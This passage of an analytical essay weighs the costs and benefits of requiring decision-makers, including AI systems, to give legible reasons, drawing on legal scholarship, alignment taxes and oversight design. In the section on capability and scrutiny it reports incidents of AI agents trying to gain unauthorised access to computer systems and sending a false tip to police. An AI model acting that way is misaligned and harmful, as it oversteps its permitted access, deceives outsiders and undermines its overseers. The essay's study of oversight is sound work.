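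An outsider who can't follow a judgement may still be able to check how often such judgements have been right. "I am worried about this patient, and most of my past warnings were justified" is a reason that a hospital manager can verify without clinical training. Nguyen accepts that this works in fields with what the paper calls a litmus test, a result that non-experts can recognise as success. For example, anyone can see whether an engineer's bridges stay up. But outsiders may pick the wrong test. People who don't climb tend to think the hardest routes are steep overhangs with big leaps, but many of the hardest are less steep and require small, precise movements.

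Nguyen does not want to abolish oversight, because it also exposes corruption, bias and incompetence. On this view, oversight is most justified when the experts are likely to be corrupt or biased and the overseers are careful and well-intentioned. It is also justified when the experts' knowledge covers only part of the problem. The designers of COMPAS, the program that predicts rearrest, had to decide whether it should use a defendant's social and economic background. Using it can make predictions more accurate but may lead to longer sentences for poorer people. Expertise in machine learning doesn't settle whether that is fair, so little expertise is lost when outsiders demand an explanation.

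After these replies, the argument is strongest for tacit judgement in fields without a clear measure of success, such as choosing which artists to fund. Even there, it shows only that experts may lose some of their ability when they must give reasons. Experiments and field studies would have to measure how much they lose.

### What a stated reason is good for

The break-even rule counts each decision separately, but a reason given for one decision can affect later ones. In *Giving Reasons* (1995), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that giving a reason commits people to more than the decision in front of them. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes this as a prima facie commitment to act within the scope of the reason, one that holds unless something outweighs it.

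Suppose an official refuses to let a café put tables outside and explains that the pavement is less than two metres wide. The owner of the café next door, on the same pavement, can then expect the same answer and avoid wasting money on tables. If the official lets the second café have tables, the first owner has good grounds for complaint. Both owners would have learned much less from a refusal without reasons.

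This commitment can also make decisions worse. An official may rightly sense that one café will cause trouble, but be unable to give a reason that wouldn't also rule out several harmless ones. The official must then accept the troublesome café, turn away the harmless ones or make up a better reason.

There is little evidence on how much stated reasons bind the people who give them. Notice & Comment notes that the legal scholar Jed Stiglitz, in a book on official reason-giving, did not test whether giving reasons constrains later decisions. Stiglitz's *Bureaucratic Reasoning* says that sceptics have long doubted that public reasons have much effect, and that researchers have done surprisingly little to find out.

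Some of the doubt comes from the Legal Realists, American scholars most active from the 1920s to the 1940s. They argued that the legal grounds in judges' opinions often had little to do with what decided the case. Schauer (2009), in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, concludes that this is true of some courts and subjects and less true of others. An insincere reason can still bind, because lawyers in the next case can quote it whether or not the judge believed it. But it binds only if the judge can't easily find another reason. Duncan Kennedy, a later critic whom Schauer discusses, argued that judges can always find a professionally respectable way around even the clearest rule.

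People affected by a decision also have a claim to reasons that doesn't depend on average accuracy. Someone refused a disability benefit can hardly contest the refusal without knowing the grounds for it. Mashaw (2012) describes the right to reasons as a common and important feature of administrative law in the European Union and the United States. The claimant may also spot an error that no official reviewer would notice, such as a medical record that belongs to someone else with the same name. In the break-even rule, this would raise the share of errors caught.

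The explanation has to be one that people can use. A lender might tell a rejected applicant that an extra $2,000 of income would have changed the result. This counterfactual explanation tells the applicant how to succeed next time, but not whether the lender was right to give income so much weight. In *Beyond Transparency*, Zeynep Pamuk argues that when governments use algorithms, both counterfactual explanations and openness about how the system works can leave citizens dependent on officials and AI experts. Pamuk wants explanations that help the public scrutinise how the government uses its power.

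A right to reasons can justify some loss of accuracy, but probably not an unlimited loss. In the example above, the requirement doubles the number of wrong decisions. Benefit claimants might reasonably prefer fewer wrong refusals to better explanations, especially if appealing takes months.

### Capability, scrutiny and competition

In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue that advances in AI capability cannot come at the expense of scrutability, which is how open a system is to examination. They open with a series of incidents from 2026. In one, OpenAI's agents spent several days trying to gain unauthorised access to computer systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at OpenAI itself. In another, Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department.

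The people harmed had not chosen to use these agents, so *L* has to include harm to outsiders as well as to customers. Overseers are less likely to stop an agent when they can't tell what it is doing, though the incidents don't by themselves show that more readable reasoning would have prevented the harm.

Their principle is stricter than the break-even rule, under which a large enough gain in capability would justify some loss of scrutability. One argument for strictness is that nobody knows *L* or the catch rates for the most capable agents, and developers who want to release a product have a motive to estimate them favourably. But a ban on every loss of scrutability would also block improvements on tasks where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse.

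Competition pushes developers the other way. The AI researcher Jan Leike, who later worked on OpenAI's prover-verifier experiment, uses the term "alignment taxes" for the extra costs of making an AI system behave as people intend. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) lists these as lost performance, the cost of developing the safer system, and the delay in releasing it. Lost performance can be measured by the extra computation needed to make up for it. If a safer model needs two attempts at every task to match its rival, this tax is 100%.

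Leike argues that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and the rivals became more widely used. The products differed in other ways too, as Leike acknowledges, so the safeguards may not have been the cause.

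The break-even rule shows how competition could lead a developer to the wrong choice. Suppose a developer loses business whenever its model gives fewer right answers, but bears only a fifth of the harm from uncaught errors, while other people bear the rest. Legible reasons then benefit the developer only when *L* exceeds 12.5 instead of 2.5, even though unexplained answers do more harm than good once *L* exceeds 5. Making developers liable for the harm would narrow this gap. Enforcing the same standard for every company would remove the fear of losing customers to a less careful rival.

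Customers may sometimes prefer the safer product. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred models trained to follow instructions over similar-sized models without that training, so for them the alignment tax was negative. A company that has to check a model's answers might also pay for answers that are easier to check.

A high tax is also easier to accept when an AI system does not have to compete in a market. Leike gives the example of systems used for safety research. If that research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a tax of 1,000% would raise its cost to only 11%. A developer could therefore require legible reasoning for such research even if it did not require it for its commercial products.

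### Cheaper arrangements

An organisation can reduce the cost by requiring reasons only where the stakes are high. Suppose that *L* is 1 for nine decisions in ten and 5 for the rest. With the original catch rates, the average values are as follows:

| Policy | Minor decisions | Serious decisions | All decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never require reasons | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.576 |
| Always require reasons | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.488 |
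| Require reasons for serious decisions | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.596 |

Always requiring reasons is the worst policy here, because the lost accuracy on minor decisions outweighs the gain on serious ones. Courts are already selective about giving reasons to some extent. Katz and Zamir (2025) observe in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* that many judicial decisions come without detailed reasons or without any.

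The selective policy gives up protection against serious errors in cases that looked minor, such as when a patient's mild complaint is the first sign of a dangerous illness. Decision-makers who dislike writing reasons may also classify too many cases as minor. People affected by minor decisions lose an explanation they may feel they are owed.

Where results are quick and clear, an organisation can judge people by their track record and let them decide as they like. In the forecasting tournament, people held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for their method. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and Garcez, 2026) also proposes more emphasis on monitoring outcomes when holding AI systems to account.

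But a short record can mislead. Someone who is right 60% of the time has a 38% chance of getting at least seven decisions out of ten right, but only about a 2.5% chance of getting at least 70 out of 100 right. An organisation that relies on records must therefore put up with many errors before it can identify a poor decision-maker. It also gives up the chance to stop a particular error beforehand, so relying on records is a bad way to prevent rare disasters. A decision-maker's good average is little comfort to a person harmed by one decision. A model's record on familiar tasks also may not carry over to new ones.

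Reviewing a random sample of decisions saves writing and reading time. If reviewers examine 5% of decisions, a single corrupt decision has a 95% chance of escaping review, but if someone makes 50, there is a 92% chance that reviewers will examine at least one. Sampling is therefore better at finding repeated faults than at stopping a single serious mistake, and it gives up most of the direct benefit of catching errors.

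Asking for reasons for only a sample of decisions may help less than it seems to. If people don't know which decisions reviewers will pick, they have to be ready to defend all of them, and may still avoid whatever they can't explain. Reviewers could reduce that pressure by accepting "I had a strong impression" as an answer and then checking how such impressions turn out, but this would make favouritism easier to hide until enough results had come in.

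Finally, one person or model can decide while another explains. If the decision-maker remained 80% accurate and the explanations let reviewers catch four-fifths of the errors, an answer would be worth 0.8 − 0.04*L*, which beats both of the original arrangements whatever the value of *L*. Even if reviewers caught only 60% of the errors, separating the roles would be better than making the decision-maker give legible reasons and become less accurate. But having no explanations would be better if the explainer made wrong answers so convincing that reviewers caught fewer than a fifth of the errors.

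When someone else writes the reasons, the decision-maker loses any improvement that comes from having to think of them. In Liu's research, Chinese judges became more biased under this arrangement. Readers also lose assurance that the explanation describes how the decision was made. The commitment that Schauer described is weaker too, since a judge may not feel bound by a reason that a clerk chose. The judge could read the clerk's draft carefully and adopt or change the reason, but that would use up some of the time saved.
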